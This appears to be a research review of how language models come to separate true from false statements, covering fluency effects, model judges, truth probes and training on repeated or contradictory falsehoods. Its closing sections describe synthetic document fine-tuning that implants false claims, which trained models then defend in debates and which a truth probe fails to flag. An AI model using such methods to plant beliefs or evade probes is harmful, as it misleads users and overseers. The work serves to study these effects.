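Psychologists can change how easy a statement is to read, without repeating it, by changing its print colour. With a model, researchers can instead change the wording while keeping the meaning. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation to statements, translated them, or rearranged them in the style of Yoda from Star Wars. They measured the effect on predictability using perplexity, which is the exponential of average surprisal. A perplexity of 20 means that the text was as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens at every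 step.

They then measured how well ten models separated true statements from false ones, using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On simple statements in their original wording, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored at least 0.96. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, both for P(True) and for probes that read the model's internal activations. On a harder set of exam questions, the AUC fell about as steeply for questions that the model normally answered correctly.

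Unfamiliar wording thus makes it harder for a model to tell truth from falsehood. Perplexity can't fully explain this, because translation into French or Spanish lowered the AUC without measurably raising perplexity, and a typo can remove information as well as make text less predictable.

This still differs from the effect of fluency in people. If every true statement scored 0.9 and every false one 0.3, and awkward wording lowered all the scores by 0.2, the model would rate awkward statements as less true, as the fluency account predicts. But the AUC would stay at 1, because every true statement would still score higher than every false one. Haller and colleagues therefore did not test whether predictable wording makes a claim seem truer. In the fluency-conditional account of human judgments, ease also makes people worse at telling true from false, whereas these models did better with predictable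 text.

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measured how well predictability alone indicates truth. They compared several scores on about 6,000 statements in each of eight languages. One of these was a contrast between two probabilities of the same claim:

evidence = log P(claim | a description of factual statements) − log P(claim | a description of false statements)

How predictable the wording is in general should affect both terms, so much of its influence cancels out. For example, suppose a clumsy true sentence has log-probabilities of −40 and −42 under the two descriptions, and a smooth falsehood has −15 and −14. The falsehood is far more probable under either description, but its evidence score is −1, while the true sentence scores 2.

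| Score (AUC) | English | Hindi | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| P(True) relative to P(False) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Contrast between descriptions | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

In English, a statement's predictability was a better indicator of whether it was true than P(True) alone, and nearly as good as P(True) relative to P(False). A model's truth ratings would therefore correlate with surprisal even if they depended only on whether the statements were true.

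### Model judges and predictable text

Developers often use one model to grade another's output, and these grades provide further evidence on predictability. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 score sentences that described a set of data. They subtracted the human score for each sentence from the model's score, then correlated these differences with the sentences' log-probabilities. A positive correlation means the model overrated predictable sentences.

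The overall correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2. Most of the ratings were of quality, but one criterion was correctness, meaning whether the sentence matched the data. The correlations for correctness were 0.36 and 0.21. When the researchers put strongly biased examples and their human scores in the prompt, Llama 2's correlation for correctness fell to about zero, but GPT-3.5's fell only to 0.32.

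Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked models which of two chatbot replies was better. Most of the models favoured replies with lower perplexity more strongly than people did, whether or not the judge had written the reply. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that a judge's apparent preference for its own writing may be a preference for familiar text. This study again measured judgments of quality rather than truth, and a predictable reply can be better for reasons unrelated to truth.

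Later work disputes how much self-preference judges show. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) took questions that a judge had answered badly and replaced its answer with an equally bad one from another model. Judges often voted for the substitute too, and their uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. This result weakens one reason for suspecting a familiarity effect, but the experiment didn't directly test whether judges overrate predictable text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes the cause of any remaining self-preference as contested.

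In another experiment, reported in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), LLM judges saw an answer with the reasoning behind it and judged whether the answer was correct. Inserting four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning made almost all the judges more likely to call the answer incorrect. The paper attributes this to broken fluency, but here fluency means a smooth line of argument rather than low surprisal. A careful human reader might also distrust an answer whose reasoning contained irrelevant facts.

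### Whether probes detect truth or likelihood

Researchers can also train a probe to distinguish true from false statements using a model's internal activations. Because true statements are often more predictable, such a probe might only be detecting likely text. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) separated truth from likelihood by adding "not" to statements. For statements that place a city in a country, the correlation between truth and log-probability in the largest Llama 2 model was 0.85, but for the negated versions it was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false.

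Probes trained on non-factual text that ended in either a very likely or a less likely token could identify true statements when those statements were also more probable than false ones, but often did worse than chance when they were less probable. Probes trained on true and false statements worked across more varied material, especially in larger models and when the training included negations. This is good evidence that the models represented something about truth beyond how likely the text was.

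Marks and Tegmark also shifted the activations in the direction that a probe associated with truth. With one such probe, this moved the 13-billion-parameter model's answers to false statements 85% of the way towards its answers to true ones. This test is less decisive than the negation test, because the direction from one of the likelihood probes moved the answers 70% of the way. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in these statements, so the intervention could not separate them well.

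*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) used true and false statements with similar perplexity, with the false ones often slightly more predictable. Probes still generalised between these statements and an older set with different perplexities. Haller and colleagues' results pose a different challenge, suggesting that the separation between true and false depends on familiar wording even if it doesn't measure likelihood.

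Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because they used only uncontroversial statements, their probes may detect what is commonly believed instead of what is true. The two differ for popular misconceptions.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of how a model could come to represent truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model predicts text better if it represents which kind it is processing. The small network in the study first memorised individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones. If large models learn the same way, whether they judge a statement true should depend on the text around it in training as well as on how often it is repeated. A model could learn to treat a frequent falsehood as false if it mostly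 appeared among other falsehoods, but not if it usually appeared in otherwise accurate articles.

### Training after pretraining

How much fine-tuning can reduce a model's tendency to repeat a misconception that is frequent in its training text depends partly on how probable that answer was beforehand. Suppose developers reward accurate answers, and this training multiplies the odds of the accurate answer by ten. A misconception with a probability of 70% would fall to about 19%, but one at 99% would fall only to about 91%. Real training does not affect every question equally, but the example shows how a very common misconception could persist after training that corrects a less common one.

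On TruthfulQA, models trained as chat assistants scored well above models that were only pretrained, when both had similar general abilities. This is evidence that training after pretraining makes models substantially more truthful. In 2021, prompting GPT-3 to be truthful already improved its answers, which suggests that it had learned some correct answers that it did not give by default.

However, later training does not always weaken the influence of frequency. GPT-3.5 had been fine-tuned, yet it was at least as prone to accept attested conclusions as the two models that had not. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on inference problems depended even more on the relative frequency of words. They did better when the premise had the rarer wording, and worse when relying on word frequency gave the wrong answer. Relying on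 frequency probably worked for many of the training problems, so rewarding correct answers also reinforced it.

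## Training on contradictory claims: whether the more frequent one wins

The invented facts in the recall experiments had no competing claims. Testing whether the more frequent of two conflicting claims wins requires training text that contains both in known proportions. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, built such text from mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. The models had between 3.5 million and 3.08 billion parameters, and almost all of them learned only from this kind of text.

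The main text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and calculus. Each had two step-by-step solutions, one correct and one wrong, so exactly half of the solutions were wrong. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In one version of the text, the wrong solution contained a random slip and might end in 2x + 11. In another version, the errors were coherent because all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here.

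### Counting every possible error

Researchers usually test a model trained on contradictory text by comparing the probability it gives the correct answer with the probability it gives one wrong answer. Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems on which the correct answer gets the higher probability. Krestnikov points out that this test favours the correct answer whenever errors can take many forms.

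Suppose that half the training answers to a problem are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong answers, with no way for the model to predict which one will appear. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. Pair accuracy would be 100%, because the correct answer is ten times as probable as any wrong one, even though right and wrong answers get the same total probability. If the errors instead followed a coherent false rule, the single wrong answer would get the whole 0.5 and tie with the correct one. The two cases differ only in how many ways the wrong half is divided, but a researcher could mistakenly conclude that training filters out scattered errors and not coherent ones.

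Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error-generating program could have produced, about 12 per problem on average. The aggregate share is the correct answer's part of the total:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + … ]

In the example above, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5. Frequency matching produces a share of 50% however many forms the errors take, so a higher share means the model favours the correct answer more than its frequency explains.

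### Scattered errors and a consistent false rule

The two measures give very different impressions of the same models.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, scattered errors | Aggregate share, scattered errors | Aggregate share, coherent falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

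The 86-million-parameter model assigned 59% of the probability to the correct answer when errors were scattered, nine points more than frequency matching predicts. Its pair accuracy was 37 points above chance, a margin about four times as large. Training on a second body of text, in which each problem's solution was equally likely to be right or wrong, gave almost the same share (59.4%).

Small models give some probability to many answers that never appeared in training, and the aggregate share counts all of these against the truth, so the smaller models' low shares do not show that they preferred wrong answers. On a related set of problems with no wrong solutions, the share should have been 100%, but a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64%. The largest of the four sizes scored 99.7%, so its 59% share is much easier to interpret.

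The correct answer had no advantage over the coherent falsehood at any of these sizes. Its share was slightly below 50%, mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter and models tend to assign higher probabilities to shorter texts. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share was 49.3% at 86 million parameters. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast on new problems, where the correct answer's share was 55% to 57% against scattered errors and 49% to 51% against a coherent falsehood.

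The kind of error in the training data also affected the models' answers. With greedy decoding, which picks the most probable option at each step, an 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of test problems after training on scattered errors and 35.5% after training on a coherent falsehood. This gap can be large even if the shares of errors are similar, because scattered errors divide their probability among many answers. That would help a user, but it doesn't mean that the model is biased towards truth as such.

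### When most of the solutions are wrong

A language model usually favours a coherent falsehood over the truth once the falsehood is more frequent in its training data. A model with 3.5 million parameters gave the false solution the higher score in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because the false rule produces only one wrong answer per problem. The percentages are shares of pairs, not probabilities. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly on every problem would favour the false solution in all pairs at either proportion, so the small model followed the majority imperfectly.

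A model can still favor the correct answer when inconsistent errors outnumber it in the training text. Krestnikov trained models with 86 million parameters on text with one, two or four different random errors for each correct solution.

| Random errors per correct solution | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted by frequency matching | 50.0% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Measured share of the correct answer | 56.3% | 44.9% | 36.1% |
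| Measured share, solutions of equal length | 57.3% | 40.9% | 31.4% |

The correct answer's share fell as errors became more common but always stayed above its frequency in the training data. With four errors per correct solution, its share was still 36%. Even if the four errors divided all of the remaining 64%, they would average 16% each, less than half the correct answer's share.

Research on chess models describes the effect of frequency as majority voting. According to *Transcendence* (2024), a model trained on games by many fallible players can play better than any of them because their mistakes differ. When the model strongly favours the most probable move, it in effect takes a vote among the players and discards their individual errors. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that this works only if the errors are uncorrelated.

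### Predictable errors and withdrawn claims

An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper explained the results by compression. A correct rule takes much less information to store than a collection of unrelated mistakes, so training might favour the truth. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, because the experiments meant to support it failed once the aggregate share replaced simpler measures.

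One of those experiments replaced the single false rule with several and chose one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the aggregate share stayed at about 48%. The apparent gain, which had looked like strong support for the compression account, came entirely from splitting the wrong answers between two rules. Another experiment kept a single false rule but made it depend on a longer table of numbers, which takes more information to store. Extending the table from one entry to 64 did not raise the aggregate share at any model size.

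Krestnikov also withdrew the claim that models of every size favour the truth over scattered errors, and the claim that models rank coherent falsehoods *above* the truth when both are equally frequent. The second result was an effect of length.

The results fit better with the idea that an error's predictability matters. In a further experiment, each wrong answer was the correct product plus a number from a ten-entry table. The correct answer's share was between 54% and 57% when the errors were unpredictable, but fell to between 43% and 45% when one visible digit of the problem determined which entry to use, so that models could learn to predict the error. Krestnikov scored both cases against the same list of possible errors, so the difference was not due to the number of wrong answers counted. But the correct answer was still more probable than the particular error in the text, and the lower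 share may mean only that the models had become less certain.

One consistent false rule did worse than the truth at every model size. It added a fixed number to the first multiplication and left the later steps correct. At 86 million parameters, the model favored the right answer 55.6% of the time. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception, but it shows that a perfectly consistent falsehood can still be at a disadvantage, perhaps because of how it fits with the rest of the solution.

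These results all come from a narrow domain. The aggregate share requires a complete list of possible errors, which rarely exists outside mathematics. Krestnikov tried it on Wikipedia paragraphs with one name replaced by another of the same kind, which gave almost 2,800 possible errors per paragraph. Even a model trained only on the original text scored 5.6%, so the measure was useless for these paragraphs. Krestnikov could use a simpler test when the same replacements applied throughout, with every "France" becoming "Japan" and every "Paris" becoming "Tokyo". The models then gave the true paragraph the better score in 46% to 49% of pairs, which suggests that they do not filter out consistent falsehoods in ordinary prose either.

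### Style and spelling

Krestnikov deliberately gave right and wrong solutions the same format. On the web, conflicting claims often come in different styles of writing, and a model could use the style as a clue to which claim is right. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Each person had two conflicting sets of details, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Five biographies in one style gave one set and five in another style gave the other, so the conflicting claims were equally frequent.

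The researchers then compared the probabilities the model gave to short, plain sentences stating the two versions. The newspaper version had the higher probability in 63.9% of comparisons with the novel version and 60.7% of comparisons with the social media version. The newspaper and scientific report versions were about equal. Details from correctly spelled biographies had a higher probability than those from misspelled ones in 59.5% of comparisons.

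These preferences were modest and varied with the kind of detail. The model preferred newspapers to novels in 80% of comparisons for birth dates but only 55% for employers. It still preferred newspapers 64.8% of the time when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the preference was not simply for test sentences that resembled the training text. Three other models, including two trained mainly for Chinese, also favoured newspapers over social media. Among the Pythia models, a family of open models in many sizes, the preference grew with size.

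Li and colleagues proposed that a model learns to favour the kinds of text that agree with the rest of its training data. To test this, they used invented newspapers, so the model could not have learned their reputations in pretraining. For the fictional people who served as evidence, newspapers A and B gave conflicting details, and further biographies without a named source supported one newspaper or the other. A separate group of test people had only one biography from each newspaper.

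When the extra biographies supported both newspapers equally, the model showed almost no preference between their claims about the test people. When nine out of ten supported newspaper A, the model usually gave A's claims about the test people a higher probability, even though B's competing claims appeared just as often. The same happened when the clue was harder to detect because all the biographies cited one newspaper and only the volume number, above or below 1,000, distinguished the more reliable issues.

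The method also changed the model's preferences from pretraining. When the extra biographies supported newspaper-style and novel-style texts equally, the model's preference for newspaper-style texts disappeared. When they supported novel-style texts nine to one, the preference reversed. This is good evidence that agreement with other text can create and remove such preferences during fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about where the original preference came from, because the researchers did not repeat pretraining with different text. Newspapers might also be easier to learn from for other reasons, for example because they may state facts more directly than novels do.

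### Learned trust in a source

If a model learns which sources agree with other text, it may learn more from what the reliable ones say later. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages.

In the first stage, the model learned aliases for famous people. A definition might state that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, and a separate question about what xyz did would have the answer "queen". Each definition began with one of two meaningless letter strings, which acted as source labels. Definitions with the reliable label always matched the answers to the questions, while those with the unreliable label never did. For example, an unreliable definition might name Socrates when the answers described someone else.

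The second stage contained only new definitions, with no questions to show whether they were right. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable label. It had learned to make more use of statements from a source that had been useful before. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked only who an alias referred to.

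The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition about equally well during training. Surprisal alone would therefore not have shown the difference, which appeared when the model had to *use* the definitions.

In another version of the experiment, one label marked definitions that were correct for 95% of the people, and the other marked definitions that were false for 95%. False definitions with the usually reliable label had more influence on the model than correct definitions with the usually unreliable one. The model's answers followed these false definitions more than the questions and answers that contradicted them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread misconceptions could mislead a model in a similar way if they seem consistent with enough of its training text.

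Learned trust had limits. Even in the first stage, where relying on the unreliable definitions made the questions harder to answer, the model absorbed them to some extent. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new label than on those with the reliable label, and the researchers could not explain why. The model may have learned to discount the bad source more than to favour the good one. The effect also weakened as the batch size grew, and pretraining usually uses large batches, so its importance in pretraining is uncertain.

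Ordinary training text often lacks a clear source label, so a model has to infer the source from the writing. Developers can add the label themselves. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training. This made training more efficient, and adding a suitable address to a prompt could then steer the model's behaviour. It might also make it easier for a model to learn which sources to trust, since it would no longer have to infer where a claim came from.

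### Truthful personas

A single reliable source covers only some topics. To favour the truth more generally, a model would have to connect accurate sources on different topics, such as a medical website and a history book. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that it does this by grouping sources that write alike and tend to be right, and they call such a group a truthful persona. In their account, the model infers from the text so far which persona is likely to be writing, then continues as that persona would.

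To test this, they fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on other TruthfulQA questions about unrelated facts. According to an automated judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. Human graders, who were stricter, rated 32% of answers truthful before training, 58% after training on true answers and 7% after training on false ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary quiz questions did not make the model more truthful, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain.

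The result fits the persona account, but the surface clues in TruthfulQA could explain part of the gain. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model can learn to be generally untruthful than that it can learn to be generally truthful.

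In a smaller experiment, the researchers controlled all of the training text. They invented several writers who used arithmetic symbols either correctly or incorrectly. For example, some writers might use a symbol for subtraction when its true meaning was addition. In one version of the text, some writers were mostly right about every symbol and others were mostly wrong. In another, each writer was right about a different set of symbols, so no group of writers was consistently right across all of them.

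The researchers then tested a writer who had been right about three symbols but had never used the fourth. If the training text contained a group of generally truthful writers, the model used the fourth symbol's true meaning when it continued this writer's equations. Without such a group, the model tended to use the false meaning, because the most similar writer in the training text had done so. The model had seen the true meaning in both cases, but only in the first did being right about one symbol go with being right about another.

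The model also retained both answers. A probe could recover the true answer from the model's activations 92% to 100% of the time and the false answer 79% to 96% of the time, whichever kind of writer the model was imitating. If large models work similarly, changing the context could bring back a misconception that a model doesn't normally repeat, and a little fine-tuning could change which answer it gives without teaching it new facts.

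### How a truth signal can arise from frequency

The names of Joshi's invented writers appeared in the model's input. Ravfogel and colleagues removed this clue to test whether a model could still learn to represent truth. Each of their training examples contained two statements, such as one about a country's capital followed by one about a person's nationality. Either both statements were correct or both had random answers, so the first helped predict whether the second would be correct.

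If half of the examples are correct, distinguishing them from the incorrect ones reduces the model's surprisal at the second answer by up to one bit. If 99% are correct, the average reduction is only about 0.08 bits, because a model that always predicts the correct answer is rarely wrong. Even at 99%, the small networks learned the distinction, but it took around 7,500 training steps, compared with about 1,000 for memorising the facts.

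The order makes sense, because the network detects falsehood by comparing the answer in the text with the one it has memorised. A match raises its confidence in the next memorised answer, and a mismatch lowers it. In these experiments, "true" means the answer that usually follows a subject in the training text. If that answer were a misconception, the same mechanism would label the misconception true and the correction false.

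It is less certain whether natural text provides the necessary pattern. Ravfogel and colleagues examined news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as having happened or not. About 2% of the events had certainly not happened, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But an accurate article can report that a meeting did not take place, so this is only indirect evidence that false claims cluster together.

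Tests on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters supported part of the account more directly. After two false statements, the model assigned the correct answer in the next one a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true statements. When the researchers shifted the model's activations towards those typical of true statements, this probability tended to rise again. The model therefore seems to use some signal of truth when predicting text, but these tests don't show that the signal arose in the same way as in the small networks.

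### Repetition and contradiction within a document

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* that a few contradictions within training documents can change how strongly a model relies on what it has learned. They trained small models on biographies of 50,000 fictional people. When each document described a person twice, a model could predict the second description either from memory or by copying from the first.

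When the earlier and later descriptions in the training documents always agreed, a model could always get the later details right by copying the earlier ones. Models trained on these documents learned the facts but still repeated a false detail from the prompt when it contradicted those facts. The researchers then changed 1% of the details in the earlier descriptions so that they no longer matched the later ones. After this change, the models increasingly gave the memorised answer instead of the one in the prompt as training continued.

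When all the people appeared equally often, this made the models worse at using information about *new* people, and they answered only 31.5% of questions from a description in the prompt. They answered 84% when some people appeared much more often than others, as in natural text. The models trained on these uneven frequencies gave memorised answers about the most frequent people but followed the prompt for the rarest ones. Frequency therefore made a claim more resistant to contradiction, but only because the models had learned from contradictions in the training text that earlier statements could be wrong. When the training text had no contradictions, even confident models usually followed the prompt.

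Later training can undo this resistance. Before instruction tuning, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters gave its memorised answer in 87% of cases where the prompt contradicted it. After tuning, it did so in 18% and followed the prompt in 78%. Instruction tuning often rewards answers based on the supplied text, so this change does not mean the model had forgotten the facts.

### Majority claims and reliable kinds of text

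These experiments support two descriptions of how models learn from contradictory text. A model may simply favour the more common claim, or it may learn which kinds of text usually agree with the rest and favour their claims. Krestnikov's results with coherent falsehoods fit the first description, since the more common answer usually won and neither had an advantage when both were equally common. But the right and wrong solutions looked alike, so the models could not use style or source to tell them apart. Li's experiment with invented newspapers is strong evidence that sources matter when a model can identify them, because the newspapers made their claims about the test people equally often.

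In both sets of experiments, the model learned which sources were reliable from agreement within the training text and had no independent way to check the facts. In Li's experiments, the reliable newspaper was the one that most of the other biographies supported. In Krasheninnikov's, the reliable label went with definitions that fitted the questions and answers. Relying on sources is therefore still a way of following the majority, but the agreement can be about claims other than the one in dispute.

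In the cake example, if forum posts that give 450 °F are also wrong about most other things, a model could learn to discount them and favour 350 even where 450 is more common. If generally accurate cookbooks gave 450, their general accuracy could help the error spread. None of these experiments measured how many repetitions from a poor source it takes to outweigh one statement from a good source during pretraining, so they do not show whether repetition or source reliability would usually have more influence. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) provides some evidence from prompts, where repeating a claim from less credible sources could reverse models' preference for institutional sources.

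People also consider the source, but repetition affects their judgments even when they distrust it. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants rated statements as truer if they came from a trustworthy source and also if they had appeared before. The size of the repetition effect did not depend on the source. *Reading is believing* (2011) reports five experiments in which repetition raised the perceived validity of statements from both reliable and unreliable sources, even when people remembered little about where they had read them.

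Krasheninnikov's model similarly absorbed, in part, definitions from the unreliable source. The comparison is loose, though, because the researchers tested whether the model used the definitions, not whether it rated them as true. They also did not vary how often each source repeated a claim, so their results cannot show whether reliability and repetition have separate effects on a model, as they seem to in people.

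In one of the social media experiments, participants rated statements that contradicted ones they had read earlier as *less* true than entirely new statements, even though they did not know which version was right. Frequency matching predicts something similar for a model, since each copy of a claim lowers the ideal probability of claims that contradict it. Familiarity alone would not predict the participants' ratings as easily, because a contradictory statement shares most of its words with the earlier one and should also feel familiar.

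*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* argues that it can be rational to believe a statement more when it is repeated, if the source is credible but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a source gives the right figure 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of ten wrong figures at random. If it gives the same figure on two independent occasions, that figure is about 99% likely to be right, because the source would rarely make the same mistake twice. But if it always makes the same mistake on a given question, hearing the figure again leaves the probability at 80%.

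## Training on repeated falsehoods that contradict what a model knows

Most of the models in these experiments learned both versions of a claim from the experimenters' text, so they had no earlier knowledge for repetition to overcome. People often have such knowledge, and in the kilt experiment repetition affected them despite it. To test this in a model, researchers start with one that already gives the right answer and train it further on text that repeats a wrong one.

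### Wrong answers to familiar questions

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) trained four Qwen2.5 models, of 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on repeated falsehoods that contradicted what the models knew. They took many of their questions from published norms of general knowledge, as earlier studies of the illusory truth effect had, and gave each question a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. In the false texts, the capital of France was Marseille, and hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The texts imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, academic writing and social media captions. The training experiments used 52 questions, with hundreds of texts about each.

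The researchers varied the share of texts that gave the wrong answer. After continual pretraining, they classified the models' answers as correct, false or unclear. For the model with 3 billion parameters, they also measured how much higher the correct answer scored than the wrong one near the end of the network's computation.

| Share of texts with the wrong answer | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
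| False answers, range over the four models | 5–9% | 27–33% | over 55% | over 55% |
| Score of the correct answer minus the wrong one | +3 to +4 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −7.3 |

The share of unclear answers usually stayed between 25% and 35%, so the training mostly replaced correct answers with false ones and did not just make the models vaguer. The largest model gave false answers most often, about 64% of the time.

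In the 10% condition, 64% of the 3-billion-parameter model's answers were correct and 8% were false. False answers therefore made up 11% of the clear answers, almost the same as their share of the text. In the 50% condition, false answers made up a little over 40% of the clear answers, assuming 30% of all answers were unclear. Frequency matching would produce roughly these figures if the program sampled its answers. If so, what the models had learned in pretraining did little to favor the correct answers.

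The training text contained only these questions and their answers, though. In the 50% condition, half of it was false, and there was no ordinary text to preserve the model's other knowledge. Half of the web's pages about hockey pucks could be wrong, and those pages would still be a negligible part of a model's training text. The experiment shows that concentrated repetition can displace a well-known fact, but its percentages can't be used to estimate how much misinformation on the web would have the same effect.

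The training damaged the models in other ways. At first they could explain their wrong answers fluently, for example by saying that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. After more than about 1,000 steps, the explanations often turned into fragments and loops, and one model repeated "5 × 6 = 25". Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell sharply. They fell only slightly after similar training without false answers, so the narrow range of the training text was not the only cause. The fluent explanations are weak evidence that a model relied on the false claim, because the prompt supplied the wrong answer and asked for reasons.

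### Sudden changes in late layers

Churina and colleagues report that the models' preferences stayed stable for long periods, then switched rapidly to the wrong answer. When all the texts were false, the switch became visible after about 1,000 training steps. That is about a million tokens at the batch size they give, although their own estimate is about 100,000.

A yes-or-no measure can make a gradual change look sudden. If the log-probability of "puck" minus that of "ball" fell steadily from 5 to −5 during training, a test of which word is more probable would show no change until the difference reached zero, and then a complete reversal. If many questions started with similar differences, their answers would reverse at about the same time. The reported jumps may therefore come partly from how the researchers measured preference.

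The researchers also looked for the change inside the network, which processes text in a series of layers. They used the logit lens, which treats an intermediate layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, to see which answer that layer favours. In the 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter model, the preference for wrong answers appeared mainly from layer 25 onwards. Copying an unaffected model's activations into a single layer restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases, and worked best near the end of the network.

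These results show where the wrong answer becomes visible. They are much weaker evidence that the model still "knows" the right answer in its earlier layers and loses it only at the last stage. Averaged over all the questions, the middle layers favoured neither answer. The last layers also directly determine the next token, so copying activations there comes close to copying the other model's answer.

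### Implanting a claim with documents

Slocum and colleagues used more varied text and tested much more than the choice between two answers. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a finished model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. They first described a world in which the claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then proposed kinds of documents, such as textbooks and news articles, wrote documents of those kinds, and revised them to fit the description.

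The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Some claims concerned events that happened after the period covered by the model's original training text, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, so they contradicted nothing the model had learned. Others were believable but false accounts of earlier events, or subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest were blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

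For each claim, the model trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, each starting with a special marker, and on an equal number of ordinary web pages. When trained without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to mention the claim in unrelated conversations.

For comparison, the researchers tried to produce the same belief without documents. In one method, they used the most effective of 20 prompts that a language model had written to be as convincing as possible. In another, they edited the model directly, calculating a change to particular weights so that, for instance, the answer "350" becomes "450".

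### Use and defence of implanted claims

Both prompting and document training usually made the model use a claim in tasks that did not mention it, except when the claim was blatantly false. The effects sometimes reached distant topics. A model trained on the false law of gravity, for example, changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Direct editing mostly failed these tests, often changing one statement without changing the conclusions that should follow from it.

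The difference between prompting and document training appeared when the researchers challenged the claims. In one test, they told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The models trained on documents accepted the claims almost as often as before, while the prompted models accepted them much less. In debates with another model, the document-trained models usually kept to the claim and often defended it with details from the documents, while the prompted models often gave it up.

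Longer reasoning made almost no difference either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of critical analysis. In one case the model wrote that 350 °F was common advice for cakes but still concluded that 450 °F was best.

These results are the best evidence so far that training on false text can make a model rely on a claim and defend it. However, the rates exclude unclear answers, so they show only the share of clear answers that favoured the false version. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also warns that a model trained this way may be playing a role, or may treat the claim as true only in some contexts. Consistent with this concern, the model trained on a blatantly false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked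 to find mistakes in a text that stated it.

### Truth signals inside the model

A model could learn to assert a claim while its activations still represented the claim as false. To check this, Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the original fact as false. The blatant falsehoods were the only clear exception. The probe therefore did not distinguish prompted claims, which models often dropped under pressure, from trained claims, which they usually kept.

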